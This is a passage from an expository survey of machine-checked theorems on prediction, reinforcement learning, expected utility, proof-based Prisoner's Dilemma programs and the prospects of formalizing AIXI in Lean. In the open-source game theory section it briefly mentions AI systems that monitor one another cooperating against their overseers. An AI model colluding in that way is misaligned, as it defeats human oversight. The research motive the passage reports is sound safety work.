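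| Consecutive 1s so far | Score of fair coin | Score of "always 1" | Chance of another 1: best hypothesis | Chance of another 1: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.900 |
| 9 | 24 | 24 | 0.5 or 1 (tie) | 0.992 |
| 10 | 25 | 24 | 1 | 0.996 |

The mixture's prediction changes gradually, while the two-part predictor's jumps from 0.5 to 1 at the tenth consecutive 1, assuming that it stays with the coin when the scores tie. Without the extra penalty, the scores would start at 5 and 8, and the jump would come at the fourth 1.

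If "always 1" is true, the two-part predictor makes ten predictions of 0.5 and is correct after that. Its total squared error is 2.5, against about 0.57 for the mixture. If the coin is fair, the probability that the sequence starts with ten 1s is 1/1,024. When it does, the predictor wrongly predicts 1s until a 0 appears. The score of "always 1" then becomes infinite, and the predictor switches back to the coin permanently. On average, these mistakes add 1/2,048 to the total squared error.

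When the hypotheses include all computable measures, the definition requires a proof that a lowest score exists. If one hypothesis has a score of 24, any hypothesis with a lower score must have a complexity below 8, because −log₂ Q(x) is never negative. Only finitely many programs are that short, so one of the hypotheses must have the lowest score. If several tie, the predictor may use any of them.

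Like Solomonoff's predictor, this one is not computable. Milovanov (2020), in *Prediction and MDL for Infinite Sequences*, explains why no computable predictor could have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always generates the bit the predictor gives less probability. This program is a computable source, but the predictor is off by at least ½ at every step on its output.

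### Convergence on every random sequence

Solomonoff's predictor can fail to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences. Milovanov's predictor converges on all of them, as does Hutter and Muchnik's semimeasure W. Hutter and Muchnik could not establish how fast W converges, but Milovanov's proof gives an explicit bound on the predictor's total squared error along each random sequence.

Let P be the true source, and take a sequence that is random for P. For some number D, the universal semimeasure M then never gives the data more than 2^D times the probability that P gives them. Suppose that Q has the lowest score after the data x. Three inequalities limit how complex Q can be:

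$$\begin{aligned}
3K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)&\le 3K(P)-\log_2 P(x),\\
K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x)&\ge -\log_2 M(x)-c,\\
-\log_2 P(x)&\le -\log_2 M(x)+D.
\end{aligned}$$

The top line holds because P is also a candidate and Q beat or equalled it. The middle line is dominance, with a constant c that does not depend on Q or x, and the bottom line is randomness. Together they give

$$2K(Q)\le 3K(P)+D+c.$$

Therefore, only finitely many hypotheses can ever win. If the sequence is not random with respect to one of them, a theorem of Schnorr and Levin implies that this hypothesis falls further and further behind M, so P eventually beats it. The sequence is random with respect to all the hypotheses that remain.

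A theorem by Vladimir Vovk covers these remaining hypotheses. If a sequence is random for two computable measures P and Q, their predictions converge to each other. To prove it, Milovanov builds a computable measure R whose predictions are the averages of theirs. Suppose that at each of 100 steps P gives the bit that arrives a probability of 0.5 and Q gives it 0.9. R gives it 0.7, but the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.9 is only 0.671. After 100 steps, R's probability for the data is about 70 times the geometric mean of P's and Q's. This ratio would keep growing if the disagreement continued. But the ratio is bounded, because R cannot exceed M by more than a constant factor, and P and Q both stay within a constant factor of M on this sequence. The total squared difference between their predictions must therefore be finite.

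This proof needs the extra penalty. If the score counted K(Q) only once, K(Q) would cancel out of the combined inequality, which would then put no limit on the number of possible winners. According to Milovanov, Hutter had earlier proposed a similar predictor without the extra penalty and used a different technique to prove that its expected total squared error is finite.

### An exponential bound, and a way to improve it

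The guarantee on every random sequence has a much weaker error bound than Solomonoff's. Milovanov proves that the expected total squared error is at most a constant times K(P) · 2^(1.5K(P)), while Solomonoff's bound is proportional to K(P). For K(P) = 10, ignoring the constants, the two bounds are 327,680 and 10.

The bound is exponential because the proof adds up the errors that every possible winner could make. With K(P) = 10, and D and c set to zero, a winner's complexity can be at most 15, which allows up to 2^15 = 32,768 hypotheses. The bound may be far too high, since Milovanov knows of no random sequence on which exponentially many hypotheses are each best at some point.

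The same count explains why the score uses 3K(Q). The number of possible winners grows as 2^(D/2), while the probability of a sequence with a deficiency of at least D is at most 2^−D, so the product shrinks fast enough for the expected total to be finite. With 2K(Q), the number of possible winners could grow as 2^D, and the proof would no longer give a finite total.

The exponential bound improves to a polynomial one if the hypotheses come from a smaller class that a program can list and that contains the average of any finite group of its members, such as all measures that some fixed proof system can prove computable. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses in such a class are equally complex and explain the data equally well. A program can list all the hypotheses of that complexity in groups of about this size, and specifying a group takes about 10 fewer bits than specifying one member. The average over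 a suitable group assigns the data at least about 1/1,024 of the probability that a good member assigns, a loss of at most about 10 bits. Since complexity counts three times, the average gains 30 points and loses 10. Apart from logarithmic corrections, it therefore beats the individual hypotheses, so a large number of equally good hypotheses cannot all be winners.

The November README names a Lean theorem for each of these results:

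| Lean theorem | Result |
|---|---|
| `predictor_merges_on_random` | The predictor merges with every computable source on its random sequences |
| `pathwise_sq_bound` | The total squared error along a random sequence is finite |
| `expected_sq_bound` | The expected total squared error is finite |
| `class_pathwise_sq_polynomial` | Polynomial bound along a random sequence, for suitable classes |
| `class_expected_sq_polynomial` | Polynomial bound on the expected total, for suitable classes |

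The polynomial bounds are corrected versions of the published ones, because the formalization showed that a lemma in the published proof is false. In Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, "merges" refers to predictions about the whole future, while Milovanov's papers prove convergence for the next bit.

### Coverage beyond prediction

The library has two main references: the textbook *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, by Alexander Shen, Vladimir Uspensky and Nikolai Vereshchagin, and the survey *Algorithmic statistics: forty years later*, by Vereshchagin and Shen. The textbook is 511 pages long, according to a *Book Review*. According to the November README, the library covers only "selected results" from the book, on subjects including prefix complexity, algorithmic probability, randomness and Shannon entropy. The README does not list the missing results, but it refers readers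 to a separate table that matches the book's results with Lean theorems and marks the gaps. The library may therefore lack some theorems even on the topics the README mentions.

Some of the theorems also need further work before they apply to a familiar case. The library includes versions of Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which limits how complex a formal system can prove any particular string to be. Milovanov proves them for any system that meets a list of conditions. Applying them to Peano arithmetic would still require a Lean proof that Peano arithmetic meets those conditions.

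Elsewhere the library goes well beyond the textbook. It contains a machine-checked version of the main theorem of Milovanov (2026), *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, which answers a question by the complexity theorist Eric Allender. Call a string random if its plain complexity is at least its length, and suppose a program can look up whether any given string is random. Martin Kummer had shown that these lookups are enough to decide which programs halt, given enough time. Milovanov proves that for some universal machines, even with these lookups, no program can do this in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

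The proof builds a machine U from an ordinary universal machine V. If an input begins with d zeros, U runs the rest on V. If it begins with a 1, U uses a function designed to give some strings shorter descriptions, so that each polynomial-time program makes a mistake somewhere. Descriptions on U are never more than d bits longer than on V, so U is as good as V by the standard of the invariance theorem. Earlier work had found another universal machine whose random strings do let a polynomial-time program decide halting, so the answer to Allender's question depends on the choice of machine, despite the invariance theorem.

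## Which other theorems about learning and rational agents have been machine-checked?

Machine-checked theorems about agents that act mostly come from neighboring fields, which study simpler worlds than AIXI's. The closest is reinforcement learning, whose agents also learn from reward. Two of its oldest algorithms are temporal-difference learning (1988) and Q-learning (1989). In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved in Lean that both converge when they learn from one continuous run of experience. According to Zhang's repository page for the project, *RL Theory in Lean*, the Reinforcement Learning Journal published the work in 2026.

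### Learning values in a finite world

Both algorithms work in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang's proofs cover processes with finitely many states and actions. Q-learning keeps a table with one number q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. When the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the algorithm changes that one entry:

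$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\alpha_t\Big(r+\gamma\max_b q(s',b)-q(s,a)\Big).$$

Here γ is the discount and α_t is the step size. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry for the new state is 6, and γ = 0.9. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 · 6 = 6.4. With a step size of 0.5, the entry moves halfway to this estimate, to 5.7.

Linear temporal-difference learning estimates how good each state is under a fixed policy. It describes each state by a few numbers, called features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them, so it only has to learn the weights.

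Zhang proved that Q-learning's table converges with probability one to the optimal values. The weights in temporal-difference learning converge to the point where the average update is zero. These weights only approximate the true values if no weighted sum of the features matches them exactly.

In both theorems, a fixed policy generates the experience. The sequence of states must be irreducible, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. It must also be aperiodic, which rules out, for example, a state that the agent can return to only after an even number of steps. For Q-learning, these conditions apply to state-action pairs, so the policy must keep trying every action in every state. Temporal-difference learning also needs non-redundant features, because otherwise several sets of weights would give the same estimates.

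The step sizes have the form α_t = 1/(t+2)^ν. The exponent ν determines what Zhang's Lean proofs cover:

| Exponent ν | One continuous run | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | Not covered; needs a different method | Not covered |
| Above 1/2, up to 2/3 | Not covered; other methods work on paper | Proved in Lean |
| Between 2/3 and 1 | Proved in Lean | Proved in Lean |
| Exactly 1 | Proved on paper by the same method | Proved in Lean |

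### From a shrinking error to convergence

Zhang's proof follows a single number, a squared distance between the current estimates and their target. To show that it goes to zero, Zhang uses a special case of a 1971 theorem by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund. Take a random quantity that is never negative. Suppose that each step reduces its expected value by a fraction T_n, apart from a disturbance of at most a constant times T_n². If the fractions add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, the quantity goes to zero with probability one. The main condition, in symbols, is

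$$\mathbf{E}[z_{n+1}\mid\text{past}]\;\le\;(1-T_n)\,z_n+C\,T_n^2 .$$

With C = 2 and T_n = 0.1, an error of 1 falls to at most 0.92 on average, but an error of 0.2 may not shrink at all, because the disturbance of 0.02 cancels the reduction. The fractions therefore have to shrink for the error to vanish, but not too fast. If T_n is 1/n² from n = 2 onwards, the reductions alone would never remove more than half of the original error.

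To use this theorem, Zhang has to show that the average update moves the estimates closer to the target. The ordinary squared distance works for temporal-difference learning. Q-learning is harder because the proof requires a smooth measure of distance, and Q-learning's average update reduces the largest error in the table, which is not a smooth function of the entries. Zhang instead uses the p-norm, the pth root of the sum of the errors' pth powers, which is close to the largest error when p is large. The required p can be very large. For example, if 100 pairs of states and actions come up equally often and the discount is 0.9, an average update with a step size of 1 is only guaranteed to reduce the largest error to at most 0.999 times its previous value, and p must be at least 4,603 for the argument to work. Such a large p is harmless here because the theorem establishes convergence without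 giving a speed.

Learning from one continuous run is also difficult because each sample depends on the one before, so the expected update at a given step differs from the long-run average. Zhang looks at the estimates only at selected times, with longer and longer stretches of experience between them. Over a long stretch, the agent's starting state has little effect, and the total update is close to what the long-run average would give. The remaining difference splits into random noise that averages zero and a bias small enough to count as part of the disturbance. This argument is why the exponent has a lower limit of 2/3, which Zhang calls an artifact of the proof technique.

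Most published proofs instead compare the algorithm with a differential equation, a method that has led to at least one false theorem about a related algorithm. Zhang avoided it partly because Mathlib has little theory of differential equations. Even so, it took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, to prove that the expected update several steps ahead is a probability-weighted average over the states the agent might then be in. This step looks obvious on paper, but Lean defines conditional expectation abstractly, in terms of measure theory, and Zhang had to connect that definition with the construction of the probability space for infinite runs.

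Several teams had earlier used Coq or Isabelle to prove the correctness of value iteration and policy iteration, simpler algorithms that calculate the best policy from known transition probabilities and so involve no learning. Vajjha and colleagues in Coq, and later Chevallier in Isabelle, proved Aryeh Dvoretzky's theorem about noisy approximation. Chevallier thought that a proof of Q-learning's convergence was then very close. Zhang disagrees, because applying Dvoretzky's theorem would still require proving that the step sizes applied to each entry add up to infinity. This is easy to prove if each entry has its own step counter, as in older versions of Q-learning, but hard for the modern version, where all entries share one sequence of step sizes.

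The Robbins-Siegmund theorem is also useful outside reinforcement learning. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager describes another Lean version, which supports a convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

### Why the proofs do not extend to AIXI

Treating each history as a state turns AIXI's history-based environments into Markov decision processes, but histories only get longer, so no state ever recurs. The resulting process has infinitely many states and is not irreducible. Q-learning would update each entry of its table at most once, which is not enough to learn anything from noisy rewards.

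*Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean*, the documentation of another Lean library, includes a formula for the number of histories. With only 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a billion histories of five steps. The proof that the formula is correct is still incomplete, as is a lemma about the length of histories. The library covers only finite worlds, and its finished parts are mainly about probability and measures of financial risk.

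Exploration is a second obstacle. Zhang's theorem assumes that the policy keeps trying everything, but AIXI chooses its own actions and may stop exploring. Because the policy is fixed, the theorem also doesn't cover the rewards an agent would earn by acting on what it learns. The theorems about AIXI's value and asymptotic optimality concern those rewards.

Authors rarely verify on paper that every function in a proof is measurable and has a finite expectation. Zhang expects that this can be done for finite state spaces, but that some published theorems about infinite ones will need more assumptions to be formalized. To construct probabilities for infinite runs, Zhang used Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which also applies to histories because it allows rules that depend on the entire past.

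### Why maximise an expected value?

AIXI and Q-learning are both based on the assumption that an agent should maximise an expected value. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, published in 1944, derives this assumption from conditions on an agent's preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean formalisation of the theorem.

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. Mixing two lotteries means choosing between them at random and then playing the chosen one. In their usual form, the four axioms are:

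- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, though it may be indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Continuity:** if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- **Independence:** if p is better than q, it stays better when the agent mixes both with the same chance of r. Li adds a matching condition for indifference.

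Existence means that for any preferences satisfying the axioms, some utility function u assigns each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers a bicycle to a book and a book to nothing, and is indifferent between getting the book for sure and having a 60 percent chance of the bicycle. Utilities of 1 for the bicycle, 0.6 for the book and 0 for nothing represent these preferences.

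Uniqueness means that the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Utilities of 30, 22 and 10 represent the same preferences, because they are the old ones multiplied by 20 and increased by 10. Squaring the original utilities would instead lower the book's utility to 0.36, and the agent would then prefer a 50 percent chance of a bicycle to getting the book for certain.

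The continuity axiom printed in Li's paper, both in words and in Lean code, differs from the usual one in a way that ruins the theorem. It applies whenever p is at least as good as q, not only when p is better, so p and q can be the same lottery. If both are a guaranteed bicycle and r is nothing, the axiom requires some gamble between a bicycle and nothing to be better than the guaranteed bicycle. Independence implies the opposite. A bicycle is better than nothing, and mixing each with a bicycle in the same proportion preserves that preference, so a guaranteed bicycle is better than any such gamble.

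The same contradiction arises for any agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another. The printed axioms therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, and the theorem is trivial for that agent because any constant utility function represents its preferences. A kernel would still accept a correct proof from these axioms. The axiom needs only a small repair, since it should require p to be better than q, and q better than r. But the existence proof would then need to use a weaker assumption, so checking the printed version does not establish the classical theorem.

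Even a repaired version would not apply directly to AIXI. Li's lotteries have finitely many outcomes, while AIXI's outcomes are infinite histories. A lottery's probabilities must also add up to 1, but AIXI uses a semimeasure, whose probabilities can add up to less. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't justify taking them from a universal mixture.

### Predicting with limited computation

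Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable. In *Stringological sequence prediction II*, Kosoy (2026) looks for polynomial-time predictors that name a single next symbol and have proved limits on the number of wrong guesses. To make the problem tractable, Kosoy replaces Kolmogorov complexity with the size of the smallest description in a language much weaker than that of all programs.

One such language builds a sequence by joining shorter pieces end to end. For example, 30 rules that each double the sequence turn a single letter into more than a billion letters. For a sequence of length n with a description of size m in this language, the predictor in *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes.

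Kosoy's second paper considers zipline programs, which interleave pieces instead of joining them end to end. For example, zipping "ace" with "bdf" gives "abcdef". Kosoy does not know of an efficient predictor designed for this language, but has one for arithmetic repetition systems, a related way of describing sequences. An arithmetic repetition system specifies a few symbols directly and obtains the rest by copying from earlier positions to later ones, where both sets of positions are evenly spaced.

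The creases in a strip of paper that someone has repeatedly folded in half are a good example. Writing the two kinds of crease as 1 and 0, the sequence begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Numbering the positions from 0, four items describe it at any length:

$$x_0=1,\qquad x_2=0,\qquad x_{2t+4}=x_{2t},\qquad x_{2t+1}=x_t .$$

ARC(x) is the smallest number of such items that describes x, and ZLC(x) is the size of the smallest zipline program for x. Kosoy's predictor makes at most a constant times ARC(x) log n mistakes. Its number of mistakes on the paper-folding sequence therefore grows at most in proportion to log n.

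To get a guarantee for zipline programs, one has to know how much larger ARC can be than ZLC. Kosoy proved that the ratio is at most about n^(1/3), up to a constant factor, and asked whether this was the best possible bound. Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, showed that it is not. The correct exponent is 1/4:

$$\mathrm{ARC}(x)\le 2\,n^{1/4}\,\mathrm{ZLC}(x)\quad\text{for every }x\text{ of length }n\ge1 .$$

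For every exponent below 1/4, Mayer also showed that some sequences of every sufficiently large length exceed the corresponding bound.

The ratio grows because a zipline program can use the same piece in several places at once. Suppose letter t of a piece appears at position 4t and also at position 2t + 1. The letter with t = 0 appears first at position 0, in the first copy, but every later letter appears first in the second copy. A system that copies only forwards must handle each such change of order. In Mayer's upper bound, handling the first few letters of each piece individually takes about μ items for each unit of the program's size, and handling the rest in bulk takes about √n/μ. The two amounts are equal when μ is about n^(1/4). For the lower bound, Mayer builds sequences with many copies, where the copy containing the first appearance keeps changing, and fills them with random bits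 that no single rule can copy in large numbers.

The result lowers the bound on the number of mistakes Kosoy's predictor makes from about n^(1/3) · ZLC(x) · log n to about n^(1/4) · ZLC(x) · log n. For a sequence of a trillion symbols, the bound on the ratio of ARC to ZLC falls from 25,200 to 2,000. If ZLC grows only as a power of log n, the predictor's rate of mistakes goes to zero.

Kosoy wanted to guarantee that the number of mistakes stays close to ZLC(x). The lower bound shows that this guarantee cannot be proved through ARC alone. It does not prove that the predictor makes more mistakes than this on Mayer's sequences, and another efficient predictor might still achieve the guarantee. For a restricted kind of zipline program, in which all copies of a piece have the same spacing, ARC is never larger than the program's size, so this problem does not arise.

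Mayer's Lean development proves both bounds on ARC using only Lean's standard axioms, but it does not include the mistake bound for Kosoy's predictor. The new guarantee therefore combines a machine-checked inequality with a theorem proved on paper.

AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean code. They began with weaker results, including a lower bound with exponent 1/6, and improved them over several rounds that Mayer directed. Mayer chose the question and compared the Lean statements of the main theorems with the text.

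### Programs that prove things about each other

Self-reference is a problem for AIXI because the environments it considers do not include an AIXI agent. Other researchers study self-reference in a simpler setting, the Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

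*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot is more flexible than a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which would defect if its opponent's code had a single extra space. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this result as a simple application of Löb's theorem.

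By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if C is provable, then C is true" also proves C. Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If C were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so C would be true. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code. It therefore proves C, and the FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

Researchers have machine-checked much of the underlying logic. Slides from ITP School 2023, a summer school on proof assistants, present a library for Gödel-Löb provability logic, the logic of statements about what a system can prove. The library is written in HOL Light, another proof assistant, and includes a procedure that decides whether a formula is a theorem. A 2026 Lean development by Berns, called ModalAgents, covers the 2014 paper's programs, which may search for proofs of any length.

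Because a real program has to stop searching eventually, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) considers DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches only proofs of up to k symbols. The argument uses a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". If the agents can verify Ψ, they can also verify that they will cooperate, and verifying this makes them cooperate. So Ψ is true, and this reasoning is a proof of Ψ, which the agents can find if k is large enough.

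*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* checks results of this kind in Lean for all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program paired with itself. People wrote the original proofs by hand, and an AI system then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, defined the programs' proof system inside Lean. The 2022 paper had assumed only that some suitable extension of Peano arithmetic exists, whereas Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific one and defined a proof's length as its number of symbols. They designed the definitions and statements themselves, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. They study this subject because some AI safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another and would fail if those systems cooperated against their overseers.

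They also worked out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The 2022 paper had left this question open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and in the new proof system it also turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. But DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit k.

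This argument depends on the proof system's axioms assigning the codes 0 and 1 to the two actions without specifying which action has which code. If the axioms fixed "cooperate" as 0, the exchange would turn a true axiom into a false one, and the argument would not work as it stands. The answer to the open problem is therefore a theorem about this particular system.

Even in Lean, the outcome for some pairs of programs remains unsettled. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof of up to k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but that proof may not fit, because it has to show that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

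Such proofs of failure cannot always be that short. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof that it will defect against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so the search fails and the program defects. If every failed search had a sufficiently short proof of its failure, that proof could be extended to show that the program defects, and the search would have found the result.

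For DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, Duclaux and colleagues prove only a conditional result. If the required proof fits within k symbols, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates. They also show that if the proof fits, the system can prove in about k symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long. Whether such short consistency proofs exist is an open question in logic.

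Two pairs in the main set of eight programs also depend on whether the proofs fit. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main analysis that they do not, and label this assumption a convention. They then simulate populations in which the more successful programs become more common. Every simulated population ends in full cooperation under this convention, compared with 95.9 percent under the opposite assumption.

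## What would it take to machine-check AIXI's optimality theorems?

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked version of AIXI, the Legg-Hutter score or any theorem about either. A search of the web and preprints on December 6, 2026 found none. In 2022 Catt listed machine-checking as future work, starting with Solomonoff's theorem and moving on to AIXI, with Hutter's self-optimising theorem as a key target. Milovanov's Lean library now includes Solomonoff induction, but its November README on Reservoir lists no results about agents. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, doesn't mention machine-checking in the announcement of its plans.

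Most of AIXI's optimality theorems hold for any countable class of environments with positive weights, and their proofs don't rely on the environments being programs. They can therefore be proved for an arbitrary such class first. Applying them to AIXI then requires constructing the class of all lower semicomputable environments in Lean. Milovanov's library has the corresponding class for sequences, but an environment also has to respond to actions.

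From easiest to hardest, the work looks roughly like this:

| Theorem | Mathematics needed | In Mathlib? | In Isabelle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value over a finite lifetime | Finite sums and maxima | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity of value in the mixture | Infinite sums; conditional probability for semimeasures | Sums yes, semimeasures no | Sums yes, semimeasures no |
| Bayes-optimality | Induction on the steps left | Yes | Yes |
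| Pareto optimality | Strict inequalities between sums | Yes | Yes |
| Value over an infinite lifetime | Convergent sums; probability on infinite histories | Yes | Yes |
| Asymptotic optimality | Martingale convergence; merging of predictions | Convergence yes, merging apparently not | Convergence yes, merging apparently not |
| Computability levels | Oracle computation; the arithmetical hierarchy | Only the basics | Only the basics |

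### Finite lifetimes and mixtures

For an agent with a finite lifetime, a recursion gives the best achievable value. With no steps left, the value is 0. With n + 1 steps left after history h, it is

$$V_{n+1}(h)=\max_a\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)\,\big(r_e+V_n(hae)\big),$$

where r_e is the reward in percept e. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, Lean needs nothing beyond finite sums and maxima. *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* already has expectations and the law of total probability for finite distributions. An environment that may fall silent does not give a proper distribution, but one can add an extra percept, "nothing arrived", and assign it the missing probability.

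Linearity concerns a fixed policy, or a single action if only one step remains. Take two environments, X with weight 3/4 and Y with weight 1/4, and three actions:

| Action | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.525 |

The last column is the weighted average of the other two. For action b, for example, it is ¾ · 0.5 + ¼ · 1 = 0.625.

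After a history, the weights change. If X gave the history a probability of 0.1 and Y gave it 0.9, X now has weight 1/4 and Y has 3/4. If the agent then faces the same three actions, their values are 0.25, 0.875 and 0.775, and b is the best. Updating the weights means dividing by the mixture's probability of the history, which may be zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so it's safer to prove the theorem without dividing:

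$$\xi(h)\,V_\xi^\pi(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

The division here involves only probabilities of finite histories, so it needs no measure theory. Mathlib's general theory of conditional probability is for measures and does not apply directly to semimeasures.

Hutter defined AIXI by an explicit formula of alternating maxima and sums, so showing that it is Bayes-optimal requires a proof that no policy has a higher value. Bayes-optimality would hold by definition if AIXI were instead defined as "some policy with the highest value". With two actions and two percepts, an agent that runs for three steps may have to act after any of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, which gives 2²¹, or about two million, deterministic policies. The proof avoids comparing them by using induction on the number of steps left. It also covers policies that randomise, because an average of several actions' values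 is never above the largest one. It then follows from linearity that AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score.

### Pareto optimality as a Lean theorem

In the example, b is better than c in both environments, so b dominates c. No action dominates a, which is the best action in X. The general claim is that an action with the highest mixture value is never dominated.

The proof is the one used for AIXI's Pareto optimality. If some b were at least as good as a in every environment and better in environment j, b would have a higher mixture value than a, because j's weight is positive.

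A Lean statement of the claim could look like this:

```lean
theorem optimal_not_dominated
    {E A : Type*} [Fintype E]
    (w : E → ℝ) (v : E → A → ℝ)
    (hw : ∀ i, 0 < w i)
    (a : A)
    (hopt : ∀ b, ∑ i, w i * v i b ≤ ∑ i, w i * v i a) :
    ¬ ∃ b, (∀ i, v i a ≤ v i b) ∧ (∃ j, v j a < v j b)
```

`E` is the type of environments and `A` the type of actions. `Fintype E` means that there are finitely many environments, so the sums are finite. `w` gives each environment its weight, and `v i a` is the value of action `a` in environment `i`. `hopt` is the hypothesis that `a` maximizes the mixture value. The last line is the conclusion that no action `b` is at least as good as `a` in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

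The hypothesis `hw` requires every weight to be positive, and the theorem is false without it. For example, if X has weight 1 and Y has weight 0, then a has a mixture value of 1, and so does a new action that earns 1 in both environments. So a is still optimal, but the new action dominates it.

The theorem doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change how any two actions compare. It also allows an infinite set of actions, but such a set may have no best action, in which case the theorem applies to nothing. This matters for AIXI because the "actions" in its Pareto theorem are whole policies, and there are infinitely many of them. A separate theorem has to show that an optimal policy exists.

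AIXI's class of environments is also infinite. Replacing `∑` with Lean's infinite sum `∑'` and dropping `Fintype E` would make the theorem false, because Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0. For instance, suppose environment i has weight 2^−i and there are only two actions, one that earns 0 everywhere and one that earns 2^i in environment i. The second action's weighted sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which Lean evaluates as 0. Both actions therefore count as optimal, although the second dominates the first. The infinite version needs a hypothesis that the sums converge. Convergence is easy to prove if the values lie between 0 and 1 and the weights have a finite sum.

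### Infinite lifetimes

An infinite lifetime seems to call for probabilities on infinite histories, but the definition of value can do without them. Wyeth and Hutter write it as a sum over finite histories:

$$V_\nu^\pi=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{h\text{ of length }t}\gamma_t\, r_t\,\nu^\pi(h).$$

Here ν^π(h) is the probability that policy π and environment ν together produce h. For each t there are finitely many histories, and if the rewards lie between 0 and 1, these histories contribute at most γ_t in total. The whole sum converges because the sum of the discounts γ_t converges. Proving linearity then requires swapping two infinite sums, which is allowed because no term is negative. The Pareto theorem also carries over.

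To prove that an optimal policy exists, let the agent always choose an action that is best if it acts optimally from then on. After m steps, it can lose at most the share of the discount that remains. With the discount 0.95^t, that share is about 0.006 after 100 steps, so the policy's total shortfall is at most 0.006. The same argument works for every m, and the remaining share shrinks to zero as m grows, so the shortfall is zero.

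Without a discount, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/n if it stops at step n, and nothing if it never stops. Stopping one step later always gives a larger reward, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter allow goals other than a sum of rewards, but their existence theorem requires the goal to be continuous, which excludes cases like this one.

Claims that hold "with probability one" require probabilities on infinite histories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem constructs them, as it did in Zhang's work on Q-learning. *Lean Machine Learning*, the documentation of another Lean library, cites Etienne Marion's 2025 formalization of the theorem in Mathlib. Isabelle's probability library also contains a formalization. An environment that may stop again needs the extra percept, with a rule that only the same percept can follow it.

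### Convergence with probability one

The self-optimising theorem has a one-line proof on paper, but two of its steps need real probability theory.

One is that the true environment μ keeps its weight in the mixture. The proof uses the ratio ξ(h_t)/μ(h_t), where h_t is the history after t steps. In the true environment, the expected next value of this ratio is never above its current value, which makes it a supermartingale. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, a supermartingale that is never negative converges to a finite limit with probability one. The weight of μ is a constant divided by this ratio, so it cannot go to zero. Mathlib has Doob's theorem, and so does the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's main collection of finished developments.

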